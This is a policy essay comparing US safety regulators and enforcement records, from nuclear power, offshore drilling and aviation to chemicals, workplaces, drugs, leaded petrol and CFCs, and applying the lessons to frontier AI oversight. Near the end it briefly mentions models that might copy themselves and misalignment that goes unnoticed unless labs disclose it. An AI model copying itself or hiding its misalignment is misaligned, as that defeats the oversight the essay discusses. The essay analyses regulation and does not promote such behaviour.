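Critics wanted to go further and split the agency, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 made the idea more urgent. Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency that could focus on approving plants and presumably approve them faster. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). So some of the support for America's best-known separation of safety from promotion came from people who wanted more reactors sooner.

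### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department set up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency sold companies the right to drill in federal waters, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated safety on the rigs. In a booklet, the MMS described its mission as managing minerals and revenues to "enhance public and trust benefits, promote responsible use, and realize fair value", which covers safety only if "responsible use" includes it.

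Royalties gave the government a reason to keep oil flowing. Suppose a platform produces 50,000 barrels a day at $80 a barrel, and the government takes a royalty of 18.75%. An inspector who shuts the platform for a day delays $750,000 of public income. By comparison, the MMS collected $919,000 in safety penalties in all of 2009.

*Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (Lewis, Kendall and Suh, 2010) is an internal review based partly on interviews with over 140 employees. It cites a consultant's estimate that offshore oil production had risen by 185% since 1982 while the agency's staffing had fallen by 36% since 1983. If the estimate is right, oil production per agency employee was about four and a half times what it had been in the early 1980s.

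In the Gulf of Mexico, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities, or one for every 54, while five inspectors covered 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. The same agency oversaw both regions under the same mandate, so the mandate alone cannot explain why the Gulf was so short of inspectors. Drilling had boomed in the Gulf, and staffing had not kept up. In the New Orleans district, requests to modify drilling permits rose by 71% in four years, and some companies called one district office after another until an engineer approved their requests.

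Inspectors had no prospect of promotion above the district office. Almost half of those surveyed said they had not had enough training, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they had come to inspect. Federal law required periodic unannounced inspections, but these were rare, partly because Coast Guard security rules required a day's notice at some facilities.

Most of the inspectors interviewed said companies often pressed them to report fewer violations. One inspector reported several violations on his first day on a platform, and the company called to complain about his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office. Another inspector arrived at a platform to find the operator had flown in the inspector's brother to act as its compliance officer. Many inspectors felt their managers gave companies the benefit of the doubt.

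Lewis and colleagues were senior officials of the department they were reviewing, and they reported to a secretary who had already decided to break up the MMS. This gave them some reason to criticize the old structure, but their staffing figures do not depend on anyone's opinion of it.

The disaster that prompted the review began on 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in 5,000 feet of water, killed 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, which by the figures in Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* is almost twenty times what the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but also found complacency and weak oversight in government. Safety+Health's *Blame to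 go around* quotes the commission's judgement that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar agreed, complaining in remarks quoted by The Regulatory Review that the MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions". He abolished the agency on 18 June 2010, and by October 2011 separate bodies within his department handled revenue, leasing and safety.

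### The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 and made it responsible for both promoting civil flying and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a cargo fire brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. Years earlier, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire-suppression equipment in such cargo holds. The FAA had declined, partly because of the cost.

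Later that year Congress removed the promotion of air commerce from the FAA's duties and made safety the highest priority, but the FAA still had a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who settled the final text wanted to address a public perception that the agency's duties conflicted, and they wrote that they did not mean to require any change in its organisation or functions.

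The FAA has never employed enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees at Boeing, but under a system that began there in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

Delegation gives the FAA access to expertise it lacks and lets its own engineers concentrate on unfamiliar risks. But a Boeing employee who delays a Boeing aircraft may face consequences at work. The House transport committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who replied perceived undue pressure.

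Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing at first told the FAA that the software would move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials assessing the plane's safety did not learn of the change.

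On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. FAA analysts estimated soon afterwards that, without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency issued instructions for pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same software helped bring down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing 157 people. Most other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did.

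The rival explanation, that officials wanted safety but lacked knowledge, accounts for part of this. In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Ignorance explains the FAA's original approval better than its conduct in the months after the Lion Air crash, when it had its own estimate of the danger. Even then, its officials may have believed that pilots who knew about the fault could handle it.

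### Did the dual mandate cause the failures?

Reformers blamed the dual mandate after several disasters, but a fair comparison also needs its successes and the failures of agencies without one.

| Industry and period | Who policed it | Safety record |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1954–1975 | An agency that also promoted it | Some fuel melted at one commercial reactor in 1966 |
| US nuclear power since 1975 | A separate safety agency | Half a core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979; nothing comparable since |
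| French nuclear power, 1973–1991 | A service inside the industry ministry | A small amount of fuel melted in 1980 |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2001–2011 | An agency inside the trade ministry, which promoted nuclear power | Three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011 |
| US offshore oil, 1982–2010 | An agency that also sold leases and collected revenue | Deepwater Horizon |
| US airlines, 1958–1996 | An agency that also promoted flying | Many fatal crashes, but at a falling rate |
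| US airlines since 1996 | The same agency, with less of a duty to promote | Very few fatal crashes at home; Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice abroad |

These cases are few, and they differ in more than their mandates. For example, America had far more large reactors running in 1979 than in 1966. But a dual mandate does not make disaster inevitable. France built most of its present reactors while its safety officials worked for the industry ministry, and it had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island during that time.

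In his thesis, Carrigan compared a wide range of US federal agencies and found that regulators with other important functions performed worse, as critics would expect. That doesn't show that combining functions caused this, since Congress may give such agencies harder jobs. He also argues that splitting an agency can make matters worse, because tasks with conflicting aims may still need close coordination. Defenders of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, likewise argued in 2010 that examining banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy. Congress let it keep both roles.

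An agency can also separate its functions internally. The MMS ran its revenue programme mainly from Colorado, while its inspectors worked in the Gulf, so the staff who counted royalties could not shut down a platform. But leasing and safety belonged to the same programme. Carrigan points out that separating functions reduces conflict but makes it harder for staff to share what they know.

Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, a book developed from his thesis, challenges the view that competing missions caused the failures before the Gulf spill, the financial crisis and Fukushima. His main objection is that politicians and the public help set an agency's priorities whatever its structure. *Reform in Real Time* describes growing political and social pressure for offshore development in the years before the spill. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College website, argues similarly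 that the MMS did exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected of it when it hurried BP's permit through.

If politics was the cause, splitting the agency should have changed little, and there is some evidence of that. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the new offshore safety bureau. Under Salazar's plan, the leasing and safety bureaus both reported to the same assistant secretary, so one official still had to weigh drilling against safety, though one level higher than before.

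Political pressure explains the AEC's behaviour less well. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC was pressing for faster licensing, so if the AEC had only been following the committee's wishes, it would have had little reason to hide the cooling tests from its overseers. It seems more likely that the AEC was protecting its own programme. However, Schlesinger's change of course suggests that a new chairman and an angrier public could change an agency's behaviour without a new statute.

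The 737 MAX case doesn't clearly support either side. Boeing designed the plane and the FAA approved it long after Congress had supposedly ended the agency's dual mandate in 1996. Critics can fairly answer that the reform changed the law's wording more than the FAA's work, but in that case the reform is no evidence that a real separation would have prevented the crashes. An agency that cared only about safety might still have delegated heavily to Boeing if it could not hire enough engineers. Congress also wanted more delegation, and encouraged it in a law that Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

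Aviation's wider safety record is even harder for critics to explain. In 1996, the ValuJet crash and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 killed 340 people. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash from February 2009 until January 2025, when one of their planes collided with an army helicopter over Washington, killing 67. Flying had also been getting safer for decades before 1996, while the FAA still had its full duty to promote aviation.

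Promotion and safety probably conflict less in aviation than in nuclear power or drilling. Passengers who fear an airline can choose another, so a company that cuts corners may lose customers. Crashes have also happened often enough for investigators to learn from them, and the FAA cannot hide them because a separate board investigates them and publishes its findings. The AEC, by contrast, could hide its cooling tests because it had paid for them, run them and judged them itself.

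### What the separate nuclear regulator achieved

In a post on its history, the NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The early results were mixed. On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on.

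The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and less than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. In studies over two decades, researchers found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. The old Atomic Energy Commission was partly responsible for the accident, since it had approved the plant's construction before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved its operation.

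Afterwards the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and set up an office to study malfunctions. Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors also produced power much more of the time, which suggests that the new rules did more than hinder them. Some of the credit belongs to a body the industry founded in 1979 to inspect its own plants.

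The near halt in American reactor orders, which critics blame on the NRC, began before the Three Mile Island accident and the rules that followed it. Utilities placed the last orders of that period in 1978, when growth in demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. According to Walker and Wellock, the NRC issued full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years or so from August 1980. New York State, not the NRC, blocked the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island by refusing to take part in emergency planning.

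The NRC may still have been too cautious. Its officials took the blame for accidents and got no credit for electricity, much like the drug regulators Viscusi described. Excessive caution can also lead to deaths if utilities burn coal instead of building reactors. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, in *Electricity generation and health* (2007), estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so generating the same electricity from coal would cause about 200 deaths a year at that rate. A modern coal plant with good filters would cause far fewer deaths, and a gas plant fewer still. Nobody knows how many reactors utilities would have built under looser rules.

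The NRC probably made existing reactors safer and made new ones harder to build than their danger justified, though the second effect is much more difficult to measure. Politicians have since moved it partway back towards a dual mandate. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

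CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department. This history gives some reason to fear that it will lose staff or influence when its findings threaten sales. Moving it to another department would help only if the president and Congress wanted it to put safety first. Publishing test results and having an independent body investigate accidents would probably do more, because any department would then find it harder to hide bad news.

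## Safety laws on paper and safety laws enforced

Since Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant. Most safety agencies have no comparable presence at the sites they regulate. Officials can enforce less than the law requires even if their agency has no duty to promote its industry and no company has captured it.

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a frightened public wants reassurance and gets it when a law passes. In his account, people then stop paying attention to the law, while the regulated companies keep dealing with the agency that enforces it for decades and win concessions on how it is applied. Scholars call such laws symbolic legislation.

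A safety law can also fail without anyone wanting it to. The law may require officials to prove that a product is dangerous when the manufacturer holds most of the data. The agency may have too few inspectors, or its fines may cost companies less than compliance would. A court may strike down a rule that took years to write. But if legislators leave such a defect in place for decades, they probably don't mind it much.

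### Toxic chemicals and asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 directs the EPA to regulate industrial chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and companies could keep selling them without a review (Bergeson and Engler, *TSCA Chemical Safety*, 2026).

By 1994 the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2% of these chemicals and restricted five, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Nineteen years later, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* still listed only five restricted chemicals or classes of chemicals. They included PCBs, which Congress had singled out for a ban in the act, and asbestos, though a court had overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban.

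The figure of five out of 62,000 exaggerates the gap, because many of the chemicals are harmless and companies had stopped making many others. In 2019 the EPA found that fewer than half of the 86,000 chemicals then on its list were still in commercial use. But with so few reviews, nobody could say how many of those in use were dangerous.

EPA officials told GAO in 2006 that the standard for proving unreasonable risk was so high that it generally discouraged them from trying to ban or restrict existing chemicals. The act also made the EPA choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately.

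The EPA learned how demanding this was when it tried to ban asbestos, a mineral whose fibres cause cancer and lung disease, usually decades after people breathe them in. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges said the EPA had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing, when it should have considered the options in between, such as warning labels and exposure limits, and shown that the cheaper ones were inadequate. They also said it had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might not stop cars as well.

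The EPA expected its asbestos ban to save between 148 and 202 lives over 13 years at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or very roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. That was reasonable by the standards of other safety rules, but some parts of the ban cost far more per life. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The judges observed that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more people over the same period than the EPA expected to save by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

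The judges had a fair point about pipe, but they demanded so much analysis that it became hard for the EPA to restrict anything. They let the EPA keep its ban only on products that nobody was making, importing or processing when it issued the rule, so the surviving part cost existing businesses almost nothing.

American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 1,000 tonnes a year by the late 2010s. Lawsuits probably caused much of the decline. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces the modern wave of asbestos lawsuits to a 1973 decision by the same appeals court in a case about an insulation worker. Lawsuits can therefore fill part of an enforcement gap, but workers usually have to fall ill before they can sue.

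Congress took 25 years to fix the law. In 2016 it dropped the "least burdensome" test, told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a risk was unreasonable, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, starting with ten. The industry's main trade association supported the reform, partly because it limited the states' power to write their own rules. In a later audit, GAO warned that without better workforce planning the EPA would probably struggle to hire and keep enough staff to meet the deadlines.

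In March 2024 the EPA used the reformed law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were known to import. The ban covers aftermarket brakes, several kinds of gasket and the diaphragms that some chlorine plants use, and companies have between several months and 12 years to comply. It doesn't cover the asbestos already in old buildings.

In 2025 Trump's EPA planned to reconsider the asbestos ban, but it dropped the plan that July and told the court it would consider issuing guidance instead (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*). At a June 2026 hearing, the agency defended the ban against chemical companies that thought it too strict and against unions and health groups that thought it too weak (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026).

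The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges to the asbestos ban on 19 November 2026. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) wrote for the court that no challenger had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. The trade associations had not shown which companies belonged to them at the time, and the steelworkers' union had not named any exposed member. Gelman notes that the ban is the first on asbestos under the 1976 act to survive a challenge in an appeals court.

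The ban is therefore in force, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers, for legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence. During Trump's first term, the EPA had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). So even after the 2016 reform, administrations of both parties could consider a chemical dangerous and still fail to restrict it.

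Future reviews may also become narrower. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the EPA leave out uses and exposures it thought unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. This would save scarce staff time, but officials would have to judge which uses were safe before studying them fully.

The administration stopped trying to weaken the asbestos ban, though a government that cared only about growth could have continued. It gave up little by keeping the ban because most of the industry had already moved away from asbestos. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the trade associations dropped one of their claims in the lawsuit because the companies affected were already complying with the requirement.

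### Workplace inspections

The main problem in enforcing American workplace safety law has been a shortage of inspectors. A 1970 law created OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and some states run their own inspectorates under its supervision. In the 2025 fiscal year OSHA carried out 30,273 federal inspections, 13% fewer than the year before.

Federal inspectors would need 191 years to inspect every workplace they cover once, up from 84 years in 1991, according to figures from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, reported in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The estimate divides the number of workplaces by the number of inspections a year, so 30,273 inspections implies about 5.8 million workplaces under federal inspection. The AFL-CIO counts 12 million workplaces in all, including those that states inspect, while OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*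 puts the total at just over 8 million. If OSHA's total is right and the federal share is the same, inspecting every workplace once would take about 127 years.

OSHA inspects dangerous workplaces more often than this average suggests. In 2025 it aimed nearly half its inspections at known hazards such as falls and silica dust, and most of the others followed complaints, referrals, injuries or deaths. An inspector may visit a roofing company every few years but never visit a law office.

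Fines are also low. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678. Suppose a company has a 1 in 191 chance of being inspected each year, and the inspector would certainly notice a missing machine guard. The expected fine is $4,678 ÷ 191, or about $24 a year, so a company that cared only about fines would not buy a guard that cost $300 a year.

When a worker died, the median federal penalty was $16,550. This was also the legal maximum for a single serious violation in 2025, so inspectors could fine a company more only by finding several violations or proving that it had broken the rules wilfully or repeatedly. An employer whose wilful violation kills a worker commits a misdemeanour, with at most six months in prison for a first offence. Prosecutors have brought 144 criminal cases over workers' deaths under the Occupational Safety and Health Act since 1970.

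Congress sets OSHA's penalties and budget and limits where its inspectors may go. Each year it attaches a condition to OSHA's funding that bars many inspections of small employers in low-risk industries. In September 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general warned that OSHA might have made nearly 500 prohibited inspections, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA checked the files for 27 of those inspections and attributed 23 to coding errors.

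OSHA also has trouble finding out where people get hurt. The inspector general's audit found that between 2016 and 2020 an average of 59% of establishments failed to file the yearly injury reports the law required. OSHA couldn't tell which establishments had to file, so it couldn't remind them or effectively penalise them.

Weak enforcement can therefore reflect scarce resources rather than indifference. OSHA's head under Trump has called hiring inspectors the top priority (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*). A lack of resources, like a lack of legal authority, excuses the agency more than the politicians who set its budget and powers. The AFL-CIO calculates that OSHA's inflation-adjusted budget per worker has fallen from $6.53 in 1991 to $3.85. It also accuses the administration of driving out staff and expanding discounts on fines.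 Unions have an interest in more inspections, but the government's own figures show that inspections fell.

Workplaces have nevertheless become much safer. OSHA says deaths at work fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023. The number of employed Americans roughly doubled meanwhile, so the risk per worker fell by about 80%. Some of this decline would have happened without OSHA, because many people moved from mines and factories into offices.

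But inspections do seem to help. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly picked for inspection with similar ones that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no sign of lost jobs. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that an OSHA press release about one company's violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would.

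The $24 calculation leaves out insurance premiums, lawsuits and bad publicity, which companies also worry about. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that regulators can get more compliance from low fines by returning often to companies they have already caught. If OSHA gave those companies a 20% chance of inspection each year, their expected fine would be about $936, enough to justify buying the $300 guard. The higher inspection rate would not apply to violators that no inspector has ever visited.

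### Drug approval after thalidomide

American drug law also had a large gap until 1962. A 1938 law let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, and required the company to show only that the drug was safe, not that it worked.

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe were already giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. While she waited, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States. The company had given out samples there for trials, and some women had obtained the drug abroad.

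Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which mainly addressed high prices, had stalled in Congress. After the Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a version of the bill with no votes against it. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked and wait for the FDA to approve it. If officials did nothing, the drug stayed off the market, whereas an existing chemical stayed on the market under the chemicals law of 1976.

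Congress also applied the new test to drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 of them and found 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective. The EPA, by contrast, had reviewed only about 2% of existing chemicals by 1994.

Parts of the outcome suited the drug industry. Legislators had removed Kefauver's plan to make companies license their patents to competitors, the proposal companies had opposed most strongly, and the cost of the new trials favoured large firms. Sam Peltzman, whose model of regulation balances voters against industry, calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that the law did consumers more harm than good. Critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962. But even Peltzman's criticism depends on the FDA having enforced the law.

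Approval before sale doesn't catch every danger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. Within two years, several workers at plants making the additive had died of lead poisoning, but sales continued after a federal inquiry. For the next half century the American government did almost nothing about lead in petrol.

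Carmakers helped change this, mostly for reasons unrelated to lead poisoning. In 1970 Congress ordered them to cut other pollutants from exhaust by about 90%, and most met the new limits by fitting catalytic converters from 1975. Lead ruins converters, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol, and the EPA required large filling stations to sell it. The agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest of their petrol, to protect people's health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule by five votes to four, holding that the EPA could act on a significant risk of harm without proving that petrol had already poisoned particular people.

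Between 1976 and 1980, government doctors tested the blood of thousands of Americans for a national health survey that neither the EPA nor the refiners controlled. They found that average lead levels had fallen by 37%, closely tracking the amount of lead in petrol. The Reagan administration had been considering looser limits but tightened them in 1982. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%, from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, by the start of 1986.

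The average American had 12.8 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s and 2.8 by around 1990, a fall of 78%. Food companies had also stopped using lead solder in most cans, so the reduction of lead in petrol accounts for only part of the fall. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

The 1985 decision counts against the view that governments never regulate because of danger. A president committed to deregulation imposed a cost on refiners, and the EPA's analysts justified the decision mainly by its health benefits. It also helped carmakers, because some drivers were putting cheaper leaded petrol into cars with catalytic converters and ruining the converters. But carmakers had needed unleaded petrol since 1975, so the new blood data explain the sudden change in policy better than carmakers'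 interests do.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, partly under the Toxic Substances Control Act, so this was another of the EPA's five restrictions. Manufacturers had cheap alternative propellants for sprays but no good substitute for refrigerators, and world production soon rose again.

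In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. As the evidence improved, governments brought in a complete phase-out, which rich countries finished in 1996. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch.

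Every country in the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have ended about 99% of the production and use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Using a model, the EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

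The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It opposed regulation until 1986, when it began to support international limits. It expected to profit from substitutes that were harder for small competitors to make, so some scholars treat the Montreal Protocol as a victory for DuPont. However, DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely, and revived it when the threat returned. It had an interest in a ban partly because governments were willing to impose one.

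Outsiders can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back.

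### Conditions that go with enforcement

The table compares these cases with frontier AI.

| Case | Visible harm | Independent measurement | Available substitute | Disaster | Organised group that gains from safety | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals since 1976 | Seldom | Little | For some uses | No single one | Weak | Weak |
| Workplaces since 1970 | Injuries yes, disease seldom | Little | Usually | Many small ones | Unions | Weak |
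| New drugs since 1962 | Yes | Partly | Often an older drug | Thalidomide | Large drug companies | Strong |
| Leaded petrol from 1973 | No | Blood tests | Yes | No recent one | Carmakers | Strong |
| CFCs from 1987 | No | Air samples | Within a few years | Ozone hole | Makers of substitutes | Strong |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Partly | Partly | For some dangers | No | Partly | Too early to judge |

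The visibility of a harm matters less than one might expect. Inspectors seldom come when a worker falls off a roof, though everyone can see that it happened. The government did remove most of the lead in children's blood, which nobody could see. A disaster clearly helped to pass the drug law, but the government set the lead limits of 1985 without one.

Independent measurement better explains which safety laws were enforced. Refiners couldn't dispute blood tests for lead as easily as a forecast, and no government could hide CFCs from a monitoring station in another country. OSHA, by contrast, depends on injury reports from employers, many of whom never send them.

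In all three successes, some powerful companies could tolerate the law or profit from it, as the middle form of the claim about AI would predict. But carmakers needed unleaded petrol because Congress had passed a clean air law, and DuPont looked for substitutes because it expected limits. A government that gives an industry a reason to support regulation may get that support much sooner than one that waits for it.

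The number of places to inspect also differs greatly. The EPA had to watch a few hundred refineries, and a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. OSHA and its state partners are responsible for millions of workplaces. Even a determined government would struggle to inspect them all every year, so the gap between workplace safety law and its enforcement is weaker evidence of indifference.

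Five cases cannot establish which of these conditions cause enforcement, and famous cases are a biased sample because few people write histories of dull rules that companies follow or minor laws that everyone ignores. To estimate how often safety laws fail, a researcher would have to follow every safety law passed in a given period.

### How AI scores

A company that loses data to hackers usually finds out eventually, but it may never learn whether they used an AI model or which one. Misalignment is harder to notice than data theft, and the public often depends on labs to disclose it, as Google did after Gemini's hacks.

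Independent measurement is weak. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test frontier models, but they need the labs' cooperation to see much of what matters. Outsiders can get even basic facts wrong, such as how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models.

Whether a substitute exists depends on the danger. A lab can sell a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon and lose almost no honest customers. A model that is dangerous because it is very good at finding software flaws is much harder to replace, since customers pay for that same ability. Asking a lab to give it up is more like asking a 1970s refrigerator company to stop using CFCs before anyone had a replacement.

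AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of thalidomide, and the groups that would gain from safety are only partly organised. Anthropic's donation to a group that supports AI safeguards was less than a sixth of what the industry-friendly Leading the Future raised in 2025. Banks, hospitals and insurers could become stronger allies of regulation if hacking with AI cost them enough money, much as carmakers did when leaded petrol was ruining their catalytic converters.

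The greatest advantage in enforcing AI safety laws is that few companies build frontier models. A government could place two inspectors at each of ten labs with a staff of twenty, while OSHA has 618 federal inspectors. This would stop working if many more companies could build such models, or if labs published them for anyone to run. Inspectors would also need the power to stop a release. Trump's order of June 2026 gives officials no such power, so a new model reaches the public if they do nothing, as a new drug could before 1962. The EU's AI Act puts more duties on developers, but enforcement is only beginning.

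## US policy for growth in the AI industry

For about a year before Trump returned to office, American AI labs had to report to the government on their largest models. President Biden created this requirement in his executive order of October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required labs to tell the Commerce Department what models they were training or planned to train, who held the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), and how they protected those weights. Labs also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until officials wrote standards for these tests, labs had to report results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on whether a model might copy itself.

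The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told Trump's advisers to look for anything done under Biden's order that might stand in the way.

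Trump revoked all of Biden's order at once, including its provisions on discrimination, privacy and jobs, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of what he thought about requiring labs to report to the government. The fact that he never restored that requirement is stronger evidence. Labs already had most of the information, so reporting it took little work, and ending the requirement cannot have made the industry grow much. The main effect was that the government lost a way of learning what labs were building.

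### The AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump's order called for came out on 23 July 2025. Of the 30 sections in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, about eight deal mainly with preventing harm. Most of the rest concern building AI faster, selling more of it or getting more people to use it. Officials were to find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI, and to review the consumer protection cases that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden, in case they "unduly burden AI innovation". The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from companies, including from Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and welcomed the aim of "removing roadblocks".

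The eight sections on harm cover research into how models work inside, plans for responding when AI systems fail, and tests of whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bullock (2025) listed those tests first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

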